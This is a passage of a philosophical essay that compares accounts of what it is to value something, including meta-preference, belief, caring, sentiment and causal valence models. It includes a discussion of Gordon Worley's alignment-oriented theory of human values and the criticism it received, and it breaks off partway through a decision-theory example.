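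Bratman thinks such policies have authority because plans link a person's attitudes at different times. Suppose the smoker plans on Monday to refuse cigarettes at Friday's party, and then does so. On Monday he intends his later self to carry out the plan, and on Friday he takes himself to be following through on it. His cravings on the two days may be exactly alike, but neither refers to the other. Bratman draws on a theory of personal identity, going back to John Locke, on which psychological connections over time help make someone the same person. If plans provide many of these connections, and general policies provide more than single intentions do, then a man whose policies control his desires has a good claim to be controlling them himself. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) stresses that the theory needs no "little person in the head who is pulling the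 strings".

Bratman's theory is also an account of valuing. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Even if the young man thinks neither choice is better, he may settle on a policy of giving more weight to the needs of the Free French. On Bratman's view, he then values those needs more. If he keeps changing his mind, he may still govern himself at each moment, because he always acts on something he values, but he governs himself less well over time.

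This is a better answer to Watson than satisfaction, because it gives a reason why one attitude should count for more than others. But the ashamed man can have such a policy too. He may have resolved at fifteen to give his attraction no weight, and chosen his career, town and wife accordingly. Few of his attitudes have done more to organise his life. The cellist's implanted wish hasn't organised anything yet, but if it includes a policy, it will have done so in ten years. A policy's role in planning may show where a person stands, but not that the policy should prevail.

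A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related difficulty about Bratman's treatment of love. A parent may believe that the welfare of two other children matters more than her own child's, and still rationally value her own child's welfare more. Bratman can say that she has a policy of giving it more weight, but the reviewer asks why that policy isn't irrational, given what she believes. Sayre-McCord and Smith make the same point more generally. They doubt that a policy of treating a desire as a reason gives the desire any special standing if someone can have that policy while believing that the desire isn't a reason. If she can't, then having the policy may amount to believing that the desire gives her a reason, which would make Watson right that authority requires such a judgement.

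It is also unclear how much it matters that the policy is about desires. The parent's policy is about her child's welfare and the smoker's Monday plan is about cigarettes, yet both help to connect a life over time in the way Bratman describes. If the authority comes from planning, plans about the world should have it too. The reviewer doubts that ignoring a desire for revenge is the same as ignoring revenge itself, since a person can reason "this would be revenge, so I'll do it" without thinking about what he desires.

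### Stopping where reflection stops

Another possibility is that whatever people still endorse when they stop reflecting has authority simply because they have no further doubts to raise. No special attitude would then be needed. This is close to Frankfurt's remark about fatigue, and it is how most people settle such questions in practice.

If reflection has authority wherever it happens to stop, a person's values depend on how much energy he has to keep reflecting. A man who paints might decide late one night that he should want to be a lawyer instead, and go to bed. Had he thought about it on a free Sunday, he would have gone one step further and noticed that the wish came from his father's contempt for artists. He would therefore value the law if he reflected on the tired night, but painting if he reflected on the Sunday.

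The natural repair is to ask which attitudes would survive further experience, information and reflection. Sayre-McCord and Smith use this kind of stability to decide which attitudes are a person's own. They call an attitude robust if it would last and fragile if it wouldn't, whatever the explanation. A mother's belief that her son is a responsible supermarket employee can be robust because she has weighed the evidence or because she ignores it, and either way the belief is her own.

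Attitudes at any level can be robust. If the man's attraction lasts through prayer, counselling and two engagements while his shame slowly fades, the attraction has the stronger claim on grounds of stability. In a stricter village, his shame might be just as robust. Stability also doesn't settle which attitude he should follow, since a prejudice can last a lifetime. If only attitudes that last for good reasons count, their authority comes from those reasons rather than from stability.

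Another repair is to test how an attitude arose. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts structural answers to the regress, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, with the procedural answers of philosophers such as Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. A historical test can exclude the surgeon's implant, which a structural test can't, but it needs a standard for acceptable histories. If the standard is the person's own approval, a careful surgeon could implant that approval too, and the regress starts again. If the standard doesn't depend on her approval, a first-order desire with an acceptable history should pass as easily as a second-order one.

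Theories that rely on a person's judgement face a version of the problem too. Sarah Buss has argued that all theories that explain autonomy by what a person endorses lead to a vicious regress. Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *In Defense of the Platonic Model*, defends Watson's theory against this objection.

### Whether only meta-preferences qualify

If only meta-preferences are values, they must have some source of authority that other attitudes lack. But first-order attitudes can have all the proposed sources too. The mother is wholehearted about her child, plans her life around him, and would go on loving him after any amount of reflection. If these things give the smoker's wish its authority, they give her love the same authority, so meta-preferences are not the only values.

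The supporter might reply that a theory of valuing needn't explain authority. Lewis, who defined valuing as desiring to desire, was not trying to explain which desires are truly a person's own. He could say that the ashamed man values being free of his attraction, but that this freedom isn't a value for him if he would stop wanting it after vividly imagining a life without love. That describes the case well, but it identifies the man's mistake by asking what he would want under better conditions, and we could ask the same about a first-order desire.

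Meta-preferences still matter, but more modestly. When a man has tried for years to stop wanting something, his wish to stop is often good evidence of what he values, because people seldom try that hard over things that don't matter to them. An observer can take the wish seriously for that reason and still ask where it came from, whether it rests on a false belief, and what the man would lose by satisfying it.

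## Valuing as believing good, and valuing as caring

If the smoker's wish to stop is only evidence of what he values, his valuing must be something else. Gary Watson originally thought it was a judgement. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) quotes the definition in Watson's *Free Agency*, that a person's values are the principles and ends he would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as "definitive of the good, fulfilling and defensible life". On this view, the smoker values abstaining because he thinks he would live better without cigarettes, whatever he wants to want.

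### Judging something good

Michael Smith defended a similar view in *Valuing: Desiring or Believing?* (1992), which holds that "valuing is believing valuable". Lewis had warned that such a formula is circular unless it explains what it is to believe something valuable. If "valuable" only means "worth valuing", each term is defined by the other. Smith explains the belief in terms of reasons. To believe honesty valuable is to believe that we have a normative reason to be honest, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of honesty whether or not it motivates anyone.

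This explains why people doubt their values and argue about them. The honest man may wonder whether honesty matters as much as he thought. If a friend tells him about a truthful remark that wrecked a marriage and did nobody any good, the story is evidence against his view, and he can answer it or change his mind. If he merely craved honesty, the story might weaken the craving, but it couldn't show that he was wrong.

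The account also handles two cases that were problems for the meta-preference view. The woman who stands to gain a million dollars wants to want bottle tops, but she sees nothing good about collecting them, so she doesn't value them. The farmer who has no opinion about his desires thinks his land is worth the trouble, so he values it.

It fits the mother less well. She believes that her son is worth caring for, but so does the neighbour, who sincerely thinks the boy matters as much as any other child. If valuing him were just having this belief, the two women would value him equally. Smith could reply that the mother believes she has reasons to care for him that the neighbour lacks, because he is her son. But a mother who felt nothing for her son, and was troubled by that, might believe the same, and it would be odd to say that she values him as the first mother does.

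### Believing without valuing

The standard counterexample is Svavarsdóttir's reader, who judges the Icelandic sagas great but isn't "emotionally and motivationally invested" in them, to use a phrase that Kubala quotes. He doesn't look forward to reading them and wouldn't much mind if he never read one again.

Smith thinks that rational people want to do what they believe they have reason to do, so he would have to say that the reader is irrational or doesn't believe he has a reason to read the sagas. Kubala rejects both descriptions. People have limited time and feeling, but they can judge any number of things good. A woman may think that the sagas, Noh theatre, beekeeping and Bulgarian choral singing are each worth a lifetime's devotion, and nothing is wrong with her if she feels nothing for three of them. Smith could insist that she has a faint desire for each, since she would read a saga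 if she were snowed in with nothing else to read. Perhaps she would, but people mean much more than this when they say that somebody values the sagas.

In an example from Zhang's *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur of them?*, a student has learnt on a music history course that death metal has distinctive musical value, and she has been to several concerts, but she gives it up because she decides the headaches aren't worth it. Zhang's explanation is that she took her judgement from other people and isn't sensitive to what is good about the music in the way a fan is. That may be true of the student, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an experienced dog show judge can see for herself what is good about a whippet, and explain it to the audience, without caring about whippets.

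Watson came to agree that his definition was wrong. He wrote in 1987, as Kubala reports, that his earlier work mistakenly "conflates valuing with judging good", since judging good "has no invariable connection with motivation". The retraction does not affect his objection to Frankfurt, which is only that a desire doesn't gain authority by being about another desire.

### Scheffler's four conditions

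Samuel Scheffler's *Valuing* (2010) keeps the belief and adds to it. He thinks that valuing something for its own sake involves at least four things, which Kubala illustrates with going to the opera:

1. believing that it is good, valuable or worthy;
2. being prone to a range of emotions about it, such as ecstasy at the end of *Götterdämmerung* or disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance;
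3. tending to experience these emotions as appropriate;
4. tending to treat facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

The saga reader meets only the first condition. A man who cries at the end of the third act and is embarrassed about it meets the second but not the third. None of the four conditions is a preference, because none ranks opera against anything else, and none is a desire about a desire. The third comes closest to being one, since it concerns a person's attitude to her own emotions, but experiencing an emotion as appropriate is different from wanting to have it. For example, a widower may find his grief appropriate and still want to be rid of it.

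Kubala thinks one can value something without meeting the first condition, and gives the example of Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time that overpays athletes and sometimes makes fans violent. Rafael is living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship and gets caught up in it. He watches matches in pubs, learns about the German players, is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and isn't ashamed of any of this. At first he doesn't notice that he has come to value football. When someone points this out and asks whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no.

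Perhaps Rafael values the buzz of the tournament rather than football itself, and he does think the buzz is valuable because it brings people together. We could check by seeing whether he keeps following football after the tournament ends. Or perhaps he unconsciously believes that football is valuable. But the only evidence for this belief would be his excitement and his evenings in the pub, which already show that he values football, so the belief adds nothing. He also need not value football merely as a way to relax. If he did, he could swap it for an equally relaxing hobby without any sense of loss.

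Scheffler doesn't firmly insist on the first condition. Jahn and Beck point out that he considers a theory on which believing something valuable partly consists in believing that one's emotions about it are merited, and says that anyone who accepts the theory can drop the first condition as redundant. Kubala's position is slightly different. If the theory Scheffler considers is right, Rafael already has part of the belief that football is valuable when he takes his disappointment to be merited, whatever he says when asked.

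Much therefore depends on what it takes to experience an emotion as appropriate. Kubala says that the cancellation of a trashy television show can seem to merit sadness, if only because the viewer is emotionally vulnerable to it. By that standard almost any emotion could count as appropriate, and the third condition would exclude only the emotions a person is uneasy about. Even this may exclude too much. Huckleberry Finn thinks his sympathy for Jim is wicked, so if valuing requires him to experience that sympathy as appropriate, he doesn't value Jim's freedom.

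### Caring, and caring about what one cares about

In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm describes caring in a way that fits Huck better. To care about something is to show a pattern of emotions and desires focused on it. Someone who cares about a goal wants to achieve it, fears threats to it, feels hopeful when it comes within reach, gets angry at people who obstruct it, and is frustrated by repeated failure. These responses are rationally connected, because having one commits a person to having others. A woman who has spent weeks hoping to pass an exam ought to be disappointed if she fails, and if she never is, we begin to doubt that she cared.

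For Helm, what someone cares about depends on a pattern of emotions, not on any single one. An emotion belongs to the person if it fits with the rest, so no higher-order attitude has to approve it, and Helm avoids the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Doubts don't disrupt the pattern unless there are a great many of them. A parent whose child has spurned him may wish he cared less and go on caring. Huck, on this account, cares about Jim's freedom in spite of his conscience.

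The smoker tests the account because he reacts much like someone who cares about cigarettes, but not in every way. He panics when the packet is empty, is relieved to find another and resents the shop for closing early. Yet he would be delighted if someone could abolish all the cigarettes in the world and his craving along with them, and people are not usually delighted to lose what they care about.

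Helm's main example is Martin, an executive who comes home from work with no energy for his wife and children. His wife tells him how hurt the children are when he misses a school play or a soccer game. He can see intellectually that they and he are missing something, but he feels no great loss, so he resolves to come to care. Martin has the right belief and wants to have different concerns, but he doesn't yet have them. Helm makes a similar point about a distant famine. Someone may want to be moved by a desire to help the victims, with no conflicting wish, and still not care about them. People can also care without such reflection. A 1950s housewife might take great pride in a well-run home without ever asking herself whether she wanted that life.

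For Helm, to value something is to be concerned with caring about it, because of some sense of what kind of person is worth being. The emotions characteristic of valuing are therefore about one's own motives. Someone who values courage is proud of a brave act because it was brave, and ashamed when she flinches. These emotions form a pattern with second-order desires, so Helm's account is partly a meta-preference view. The person need never have put these desires into words, since upbringing can instil the whole pattern. Dogs and cats, which Helm calls "emotional wantons", care about things but cannot value them in this sense.

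Helm's account describes the girl with the baby brother better than Lewis's. Helm can say that at four she already cares about her brother, and that by nine she also values caring about him.

Martin's resolution also shows how a meta-preference can help someone start to care. Helm advises Martin to go to his daughter's soccer games and make himself cheer and groan at the right moments, much as Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to behave as if they already did. Helm admits that habitual pretending is still pretending. Martin succeeds only if he eventually gets angry with the referee simply because the referee got it wrong, and his anger no longer depends on his second-order desire to have the right reactions.

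### Patterns of response or an underlying state

Martin hasn't yet acquired the feelings of someone who values his family, while Jahn and Beck describe a man, Barak, who has lost such feelings. Barak used to work through quarrels with his partner Abby, share her joys and setbacks, and give her needs special weight in his decisions. Now he is severely depressed and does almost none of this, but he still sincerely says that he values their partnership.

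Jahn and Beck distinguish two accounts of valuing, which differ on whether Barak still values the partnership. On the surface account, valuing something consists in having enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, so Barak no longer values the partnership. On the layer account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the partnership as valuable and normally produces these dispositions. Barak's sincere statement is then evidence that he still has the state, even though it has stopped producing its usual effects. Jahn and Beck don't choose between the accounts.

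Smith's belief and Lewis's desire to desire are most naturally understood as underlying states. So is the "particular kind of desiring" that Gilbert Harman proposes valuing is, though he says he can't specify the kind. Svavarsdóttir also treats valuing as an underlying attitude, a first-order one akin to desire, which grounds stable dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. Scheffler could belong on either side, because he says only that valuing "involves" his four elements.

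Scheffler objects that theories such as Smith's leave out emotional vulnerability. As Jahn and Beck observe, Smith can answer this by treating the emotions as effects of the belief. The saga reader is a more serious problem for him. Depression explains why Barak's underlying state, if he has one, isn't having its usual effects, but no comparable condition explains why a healthy reader has never been stirred by the sagas.

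Jahn and Beck suspect that the choice between the accounts depends on what people want the concept of valuing for. Treating valuing as an underlying state explains someone's behaviour more deeply. The surface account helps Abby predict how Barak is likely to treat her, and it discourages excuses, because people have to look at how they live before they can say what they value. Someone who adopts the surface account because he values self-examination may discover that he hardly ever does any and therefore, on that account, doesn't value it.

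Abby might reasonably wait to see whether Barak's old concern for her returns when the depression lifts. If it returns by itself, most people would say that he had valued the partnership all along. This favours either the layer account or a broader definition of a disposition, under which depression can mask Barak's dispositions without removing them, just as a glass is still fragile when wrapped in padding. Jahn and Beck deliberately use a stricter definition, under which Barak lacks a disposition if he doesn't respond when the occasion arises.

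### Sentiments

Rossi and Tappolet (2026), in *Valuings as Sentiments*, object to all the usual accounts of valuing, which identify it with first-order desires, second-order desires, beliefs, caring, or combinations of these. They hold that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it, and that there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. A sentiment, such as love, is usually understood as a lasting emotional attitude to a particular object, unlike a fit of anger. Philosophers disagree about exactly how to distinguish sentiments from emotions, since some emotions also last for years.

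This view is attractive because it allows for different kinds of valuing. The mother loves her son and misses him when he is away on a school trip. The honest man's attitude to honesty is more like respect. Nobody misses honesty in the way she misses her son, and respecting it consists largely in not doing certain things. One difficulty is that hatred is commonly thought to be a sentiment too, so the view has to be limited to favourable sentiments. It then needs a way of identifying these that doesn't already rely on the idea of valuing.

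Accounts based on emotion also change what a person can be wrong about. On Smith's account, the honest man may be wrong about whether honesty is valuable, but he can usually tell whether he believes it is. If valuing requires emotional dispositions, he may also be wrong about whether he values honesty. Craciun (2026), in *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?*, imagines someone who has to say whether she values philosophy or is just doing it for the money. She can try to forecast her feelings, for example by imagining that she has lost her post and asking whether she would miss the arguments or only the salary. People are often bad at such predictions, so she may not find out until she actually loses it.

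### Thin and thick valuing

Zhang separates two kinds of valuing by comparing three people in an ice cream shop. Peta thinks ice cream sandwiches are good, but she is eating one to win a bet. Her judgement and her desire merely coincide, and Zhang doubts that this is valuing at all. Peter comes every Sunday because he thinks they are delicious, and he would be upset if he had to give them up for his health. He values them thinly, which means he judges them good, wants them mainly for the reasons that make him judge them good, and has emotions to match. Petra does all this and also studies the art of dessert and travels to try new kinds of ice cream. She values ice cream sandwiches thickly, because valuing them is part of her "practical identity", Zhang's term for what makes her who she is.

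Zhang regards this as a difference in kind. Neither a stronger craving nor a documentary on the invention of ice cream would turn Peter into Petra. This difference helps explain why it sounds odd to call pistachio one of the woman's values, even though she may well value it in Peter's way. When people list someone's values, they usually describe something about who she is.

But it isn't obvious what makes something part of who a person is. If it were her wanting to be someone who cares about it, thick valuing would depend on a meta-preference. Zhang answers that thick valuing guides people to change themselves and the world around them, giving their lives a direction. Peter eventually changes in this way. He decides he wants a more sophisticated palate, takes Petra's advice, starts visiting ice cream shops wherever he travels, and makes new friends as a result. His wish for a better palate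 is a meta-preference, but he has it before he becomes a thick valuer.

Even thick valuing doesn't guarantee that a value is a person's own. Zhang discusses the philosopher Susan Wolf's character Jojo, who grows up admiring his father, a dictator, and becomes an evildoer like him. In Zhang's version, isolation and indoctrination have kept Jojo from ever learning to question what his father taught him. Jojo thickly values doing evil, but Zhang concludes that the value isn't his own.

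### The four cases

To compare the accounts, we can add some details to the cases. The pistachio eater thinks the flavour delicious, is a little sad when the shop runs out, and has no opinion about liking it. The smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes and thinks he would be better off without them, but he isn't ashamed of smoking and has never tried to stop. The mother has never asked herself whether she wants to love her son, though she feels guilty when she neglects him. The honest man thinks honesty good, wants to want it, and is ashamed when he lies. The table shows who values what on each account, with verdicts in bold where they differ from those of the meta-preference view.

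| Valuing is... | Pistachio | Not smoking | Her son | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to want | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Believing valuable | **Yes, slightly** | Yes | **Yes** | Yes |
| Scheffler's conditions, with or without the belief | **Yes, slightly** | **No** | **Yes** | Yes |
| Caring about what one cares about | No | **No** | **Yes** | Yes |
| Having a sentiment | Probably not | **No** | **Yes** | Yes |
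| Thick valuing | No | **No** | **Yes** | Yes |

On every other account, the mother values her son. Lewis can agree if her guilt is a sign of an unspoken wish to love him well. His reason would be much the same as Helm's, though Helm would add that she cared about him anyway.

The disagreement about the smoker is more surprising, because his case made the meta-preference view attractive. If he had paid for three clinics and felt ashamed after every cigarette, nearly all the accounts would agree that he values not smoking. But he has only a belief and an idle wish. Lewis would say that he values abstaining but hasn't lived up to that value, yet people normally feel a little bad when they fail to live up to a value. This smoker might more naturally say that he wishes he valued his health more. If valuing were wanting to want, that wish would already amount to valuing it.

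## Values as the causes of choice

The causal form of the generative view identifies a person's values as whatever makes them choose one thing rather than another. The smoker's idle wish to stop therefore counts as a value only if it affects what he does. The accounts considered so far instead identify valuing by the kind of attitude it is, such as a belief, a sentiment or a desire about desires. Gordon Worley developed a version of the causal view in two posts for AI alignment researchers, published in 2019 and 2020.

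### From inputs to preferences

*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, the later post, presents the simpler of the two models. Worley defines acting as causing events, and deciding as the process that leads a person to one action rather than another. Values are the inputs that determine the outcome of this process. Preferences are statistical regularities that an observer could find in the person's actions, and meta-preferences are regularities in those preferences.

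Suppose a cashier undercharges the honest man. The thought of keeping the money bothers him, but the queue behind him is long and he is already late. Something in his brain turns all this into a decision, and he speaks up. If he has spoken up on 36 of the last 40 such occasions, that pattern is his preference for honesty. If he also becomes more honest in his dealings every time he catches himself cheating, that pattern in how his preferences change is a meta-preference.

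Economists usually explain a choice by citing a preference. Worley instead places preferences causally after decisions. On this model, the man's preference for honesty does not cause him to speak up, just as Bergen's high average rainfall does not cause it to rain there. Worley allows one exception, which is that people can notice their own patterns, and what they notice can influence later decisions. For example, the man might think "I don't do that sort of thing" and hand back the change.

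These preferences closely resemble Samuelson's revealed preferences, but Worley denies that we should be looking for them. Besides the problem of situations a person has never faced, there is the problem that many different sets of preferences fit the same choices unless the observer assumes something about how well the person chooses. The model also challenges the view that only meta-preferences are values. It treats a meta-preference as a pattern in what the decision process has already produced, which isn't a value unless the person notices it and it begins to affect what they do.

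### Valence

Worley's best guess is that the inputs are valence, the felt goodness or badness of a state. A reader asked where people's first reactions come from if preferences only appear afterwards. Worley answered that they come from valence, but conceded that nobody yet knows exactly how the brain generates it.

The earlier post, *Values, Valence, and Alignment* (2019), makes the case for valence, relying heavily on a 2018 paper by the philosopher Peter Carruthers. Emotions as different as fear and sexual pleasure have a positive or negative valence, and Carruthers cites evidence that a single network in the brain processes it. Paracetamol dulls grief and pleasure as well as physical pain. A moderate pain can feel pleasant to someone who expected a worse one. Carruthers thinks that when people imagine their options, valence gives them a common scale for comparing very different things,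 such as a holiday and a pay rise.

Carruthers concludes that valence represents value, much as a visual experience represents a colour. Pain is a state in which something seems bad. Worley thinks this explains a simple thing by a more complicated one, and proposes instead that the brain constructs values out of valence signals. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

P(x) = π(v₁(H(x)), v₂(H(x)), ...)

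Here x is a possible state of the world and H(x) is that state as the person perceives it. Each v stands for a part of the brain that responds to the perceived state with a positive or negative number, and π combines these numbers into a total, P(x). The person weakly prefers y to x if P(y) is at least as great as P(x).

The mother's choice of flat can be worked through with invented numbers, treating π as simple addition. The flat near the school gets +6 for her son's short walk and −2 for its tiny kitchen, a total of 4. The larger flat gets +5 for space and −3 for his long bus ride, a total of 2, so she prefers the flat near the school.

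Worley admits that the formula ranks every possible state of the world, far more than any brain could consider. The formula also describes a person at one moment, and Worley isn't sure whether people have values that persist over time.

Other psychologists, including Walasek and Brown (2023) in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject the common currency. They argue that there is no universal scale of value and that people face incommensurable values in everyday choices. If they are right, no function π can reduce the mother's reactions to one number. This would refute the 2019 formula but not the 2020 model, because a decision process can have several inputs without adding them up.

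Some of Carruthers's own remarks also count against valence being the only input to choice. He notes that goals and intentions can lead to behaviour without any support from feeling at the time. The honest man may hand back the change out of a settled resolution while feeling little. Carruthers suspects that valence was the ultimate source of such resolutions. But he also thinks that believing something is good can make it feel good, much as a placebo does, and in those cases the belief comes before the valence. Anyone who wants to define a value as the cause of a choice therefore has to say which cause they mean.

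### Prediction error

Worley guesses, more specifically, that the brain produces valence by minimising prediction error. The idea comes from predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and works to reduce the mismatch between prediction and input, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. On Worley's proposal, a state feels good when the mismatch is shrinking.

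"Prediction" is a misleading word for some of these cases. A hungry man with no food or money may correctly predict that he will have no dinner and still want one. In a reply to a reader of *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley explains that minimising prediction error is a fancy name for a feedback signal which shows that a control system is moving towards its set point. A thermostat set to 20 degrees works this way, and we can explain how it works without supposing that it predicts a warm room.

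That clarification removes the hungry man as a counterexample but makes the theory less informative, because if a set point can be anything, so can a goal. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) makes a similar objection to the philosopher William Ratoff's argument that human goals consist in minimising prediction error and that future AI systems would probably work the same way. Almost any goal fits that description. We would still have to find the set points of the honest man and a swindler to learn what each of them values.

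### One word for two things

Worley's two posts use "values" for different parts of the model. In 2019 he used "value" and "preference" interchangeably for whatever answers questions of the form "what should one do?" In that usage, the mother's value is her ranking of the flats, which her brain computes from valence, though the post also describes values as the experience of doing that computation. In 2020 her values are the inputs to the computation (+6, −2, +5 and −3). By then Worley regarded preferences as regularities in behaviour, so under his earlier usage values would have been regularities too.

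The change matters because Worley had mentioned both rival definitions in the 2019 post. He noted that some people use "value" for the processes that generate preferences, while others count only meta-preferences as values. He set both aside as a disagreement about definitions, and a few months later adopted something very close to the first. He was free to do so, but the evidence for valence can't decide between the definitions, because someone could accept all the posts' claims about the brain and still call the rankings values.

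The mother would say that she values her son, and neither usage quite fits that. Her ranking is about flats, and the +6 is a passing reaction to the thought of a short walk. The word "value" seems to fit whatever makes thoughts of his welfare affect her so strongly, year after year.

### Levels of description

Charlie Steiner commented on the 2020 post that its causal order comes from confusing levels of description. In purely physical terms, a brain has no special part labelled "decision process". We find one only when we describe the person as an agent who could have done something else. Preferences, in his view, are patterns at a slightly higher level of description still, which would mean that they come neither before nor after decisions.

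A Mexican wave in a stadium is a fair comparison. Spectators don't cause the wave by standing up, because the wave is thousands of people standing up in turn, and it would be just as odd to say that the wave came first. Worley's exception has a counterpart here, since spectators see the wave approaching and stand up because of it.

Worley answered that this was "probably correct" and that he might have claimed too much in trying to show what was wrong with preference models. Having conceded this, he can no longer claim that preferences come after decisions, but he can still say that some lower-level process explains both.

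Steiner also objected to Worley's use of the word "values". Worley began with the everyday cluster of things that people call values, preferences, tastes and so on, but ended up applying the word to signals at a level where nobody can yet speak of preferences. Steiner found it plausible that the brain uses valence as a single currency, but denied that this makes valence what we mean by human values. An AI system should learn what people care about at the level where preferences are found, and neuroscience isn't enough for that.

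Worley replied that people often name a category first and then look for what underlies it. He had tried technical terms instead, but they confused readers in other ways. He agreed that the problem isn't only one for neuroscience, though he thinks it is partly one.

Chemists made a similar identification between water and H₂O without changing the subject, because H₂O is what distinguishes water from gin and vinegar. Valence doesn't distinguish honesty from pistachio, since the thought of either feels good to a person who likes it. If all the inputs are values, then the pistachio eater's pleasure is one of her values and the smoker's craving is one of his, which is the same result the identity view gave. Worley may accept this, since his original list included tastes.

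### Whether generators are harder to model

Worley wanted to study the inputs partly because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people or machines optimise for the measure. Preferences inferred from behaviour are a measure of what people care about, and he expects a very capable AI system to exploit even small errors in that measure. A model of whatever generates the preferences would be closer to what people care about.

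Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that this would make the task easier, because evolution is much harder to model than the human beings it generated. Worley agreed that modelling the generator is "definitely harder". He expects the easier methods to fail, and thinks that some of the relevant evidence lies earlier in the process that produces behaviour. For example, a man who has never been offered power over other people may have a latent preference for it. His past choices don't reveal it, but a good enough model of how he makes decisions might. When Shah asked whether he could predict people better from evolution alone, Worley said that he had never meant to stop looking at people.

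Evolution is an extreme example of a generator. It worked over millions of years and left its results in the body, whereas the process that makes a person's decisions is in their head now. A chess program is a closer comparison. One can predict its moves from its past games or from its code, but only the code covers positions that have not come up before. The code helps in practice only if someone can read it, and nobody can yet read a brain well enough to predict decisions this way. Shah's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the research programme but not to reject the definition, because a person's values could turn out to be hard to model.

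The example of evolution raises a problem for the definition, though. Worley agrees that evolution has shaped valence, which makes evolution an earlier generator of the same preferences. Yet a couple who use contraception don't value having as many descendants as possible. Every choice has a long series of causes, and a causal theory needs a reason to stop at a particular one.

### Heroin and learned values

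A comment on *Values, Valence, and Alignment* offers a reason to identify values with a later cause of choice than valence. Most people don't want to be drugged into permanent bliss, even though this would presumably maximise valence. Had they grown up on a "super-heroin", they would probably want nothing else. The commenter concludes that people learn their preferences through valence but don't aim at valence itself. Refusing heroin is a reasonable human preference, and discovering it requires observing how people behave, with all the difficulties that Worley hoped to avoid.

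Worley replied that watching neurons is a very different way of observing behaviour. A researcher with a detailed model of the brain would still need assumptions about what counts as a value, but weaker ones. He could also have said that choices depend on how an option feels when a person imagines it. The thought of a life on heroin horrifies most people, and that horror is valence. This answers the objection that his theory predicts that people would rush to take the drug. But then people's values seem to lie in what makes some thoughts appealing and others horrible.

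Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory treats values as causes of choice. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes their view that values are influences on decisions, built up by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the idea of telling a joke, and generalises them. After enough smiles, the person has a lasting tendency to seek the friend's company and cheer her up.

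This account fits the mother better than Worley's inputs do, because her love for her son could be a lasting influence that thoughts of him activate. The problem is that if any learned influence on decisions is a value, smoking is one of the smoker's most firmly held values. Nicotine has rewarded him many thousands of times, and a cup of coffee reliably activates the resulting urge to smoke.

### Causes that nobody values

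Unlike the smoker's craving, some causes of preference don't involve wanting anything. Hunger makes a shopper put three kinds of cheese in her basket. A jingle makes one brand of soap more appealing than another. Suppose a tumour makes a careful accountant find roulette thrilling, and the thrill disappears when a surgeon removes the tumour. All three help produce preferences, but the shopper doesn't value hunger, and the accountant doesn't value his tumour.

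Worley can exclude the tumour by distinguishing the inputs to a decision from the causes of those inputs. The thrill is an input to the accountant's decision, and the tumour is only the cause of the thrill. The same distinction excludes the jingle. The restriction is sensible, but it still counts the thrill as one of the accountant's values for as long as the tumour lasts.

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* describes a purer case, in which someone reaches into your brain and attaches a very high valence to the moon, higher than justice, friendship or food have for you. Your behaviour would eventually shift towards goals, plans, philosophies and values that involve the moon. This wording implies that valence causes values, which take time to form, and that seems right. At first you would have only a strange enthusiasm for the moon, but after ten years you might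 have a career in lunar geology and firm opinions about how other people should regard the moon. If so, values come from valence, but something more has to happen before a person has one.

The theory might work better if it counted only inputs that present something as good. That would exclude hunger pangs and tiredness but keep the appeal of the cheese. It also fits Carruthers's account, on which valence is how good a thing seems. But things can seem good to people who don't believe they are, just as a straight stick looks bent in water. The accountant might say that roulette seems wonderful to him but that he knows it isn't. If only the appearances he trusts count as his values, the theory now relies on his judgement about what is good.

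Requiring inputs to come from ordinary learning would exclude the tumour and the implanted moon, but not advertising or the craving for nicotine. Like any historical test, this requirement also needs a standard for which histories are acceptable, and a purely causal theory doesn't provide one.

The thrill and the mother's love are most naturally distinguished by how each person would react to learning the feeling's cause. The accountant wants the thrill gone when he learns about the tumour, whereas the mother is untroubled to learn that hormones after the birth helped to produce her love, and she goes on loving her son. A causal theorist can describe this difference in terms of valence. The thought of roulette attracts the accountant, while the thought of himself as a gambler repels him. But a preference about what sort of person to be, or about which feelings to have, is a meta-preference,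 whatever brain signals produce it. On this version of the causal theory, a value is a cause of choice that the person endorses or would endorse.

That combination is coherent, and it explains why the smoker's craving isn't a value. But it also means that we can't find someone's values just by tracing what causes their choices. A theorist who still wants to find them that way can count cravings and tumour-induced thrills as values in a technical sense useful for predicting choices, though the accountant's family would still want him to have the operation, and on most days he would too.

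## Values as the reasons from which preferences are built

On the second form of the generative view, a person's values are the considerations that she thinks justify her preferences, whatever caused them. Worley's causal model instead describes the inputs to a decision, which need not be reasons the person could give in its defence. The accountant's tumour makes him prefer roulette to an evening at home, but he doesn't think the thrill is a reason to play. The mother, however, thinks her son's short walk is a reason to choose the flat near the school.

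### Properties and weights

Economists usually take preferences as given and ask what follows from them. The decision theorists Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, model an earlier stage. Every option has many properties, but only some of them motivate a particular person at a particular time. Call the set of properties that currently motivate her M. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. She weakly prefers x to y exactly when

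{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

where ≥ means that her weighing relation ranks the first set at least as high as the second.

Suppose a traveller can go by plane, which is fast, or by train, which is cheap and low-emission. Three properties make eight possible sets, and she ranks them like this:

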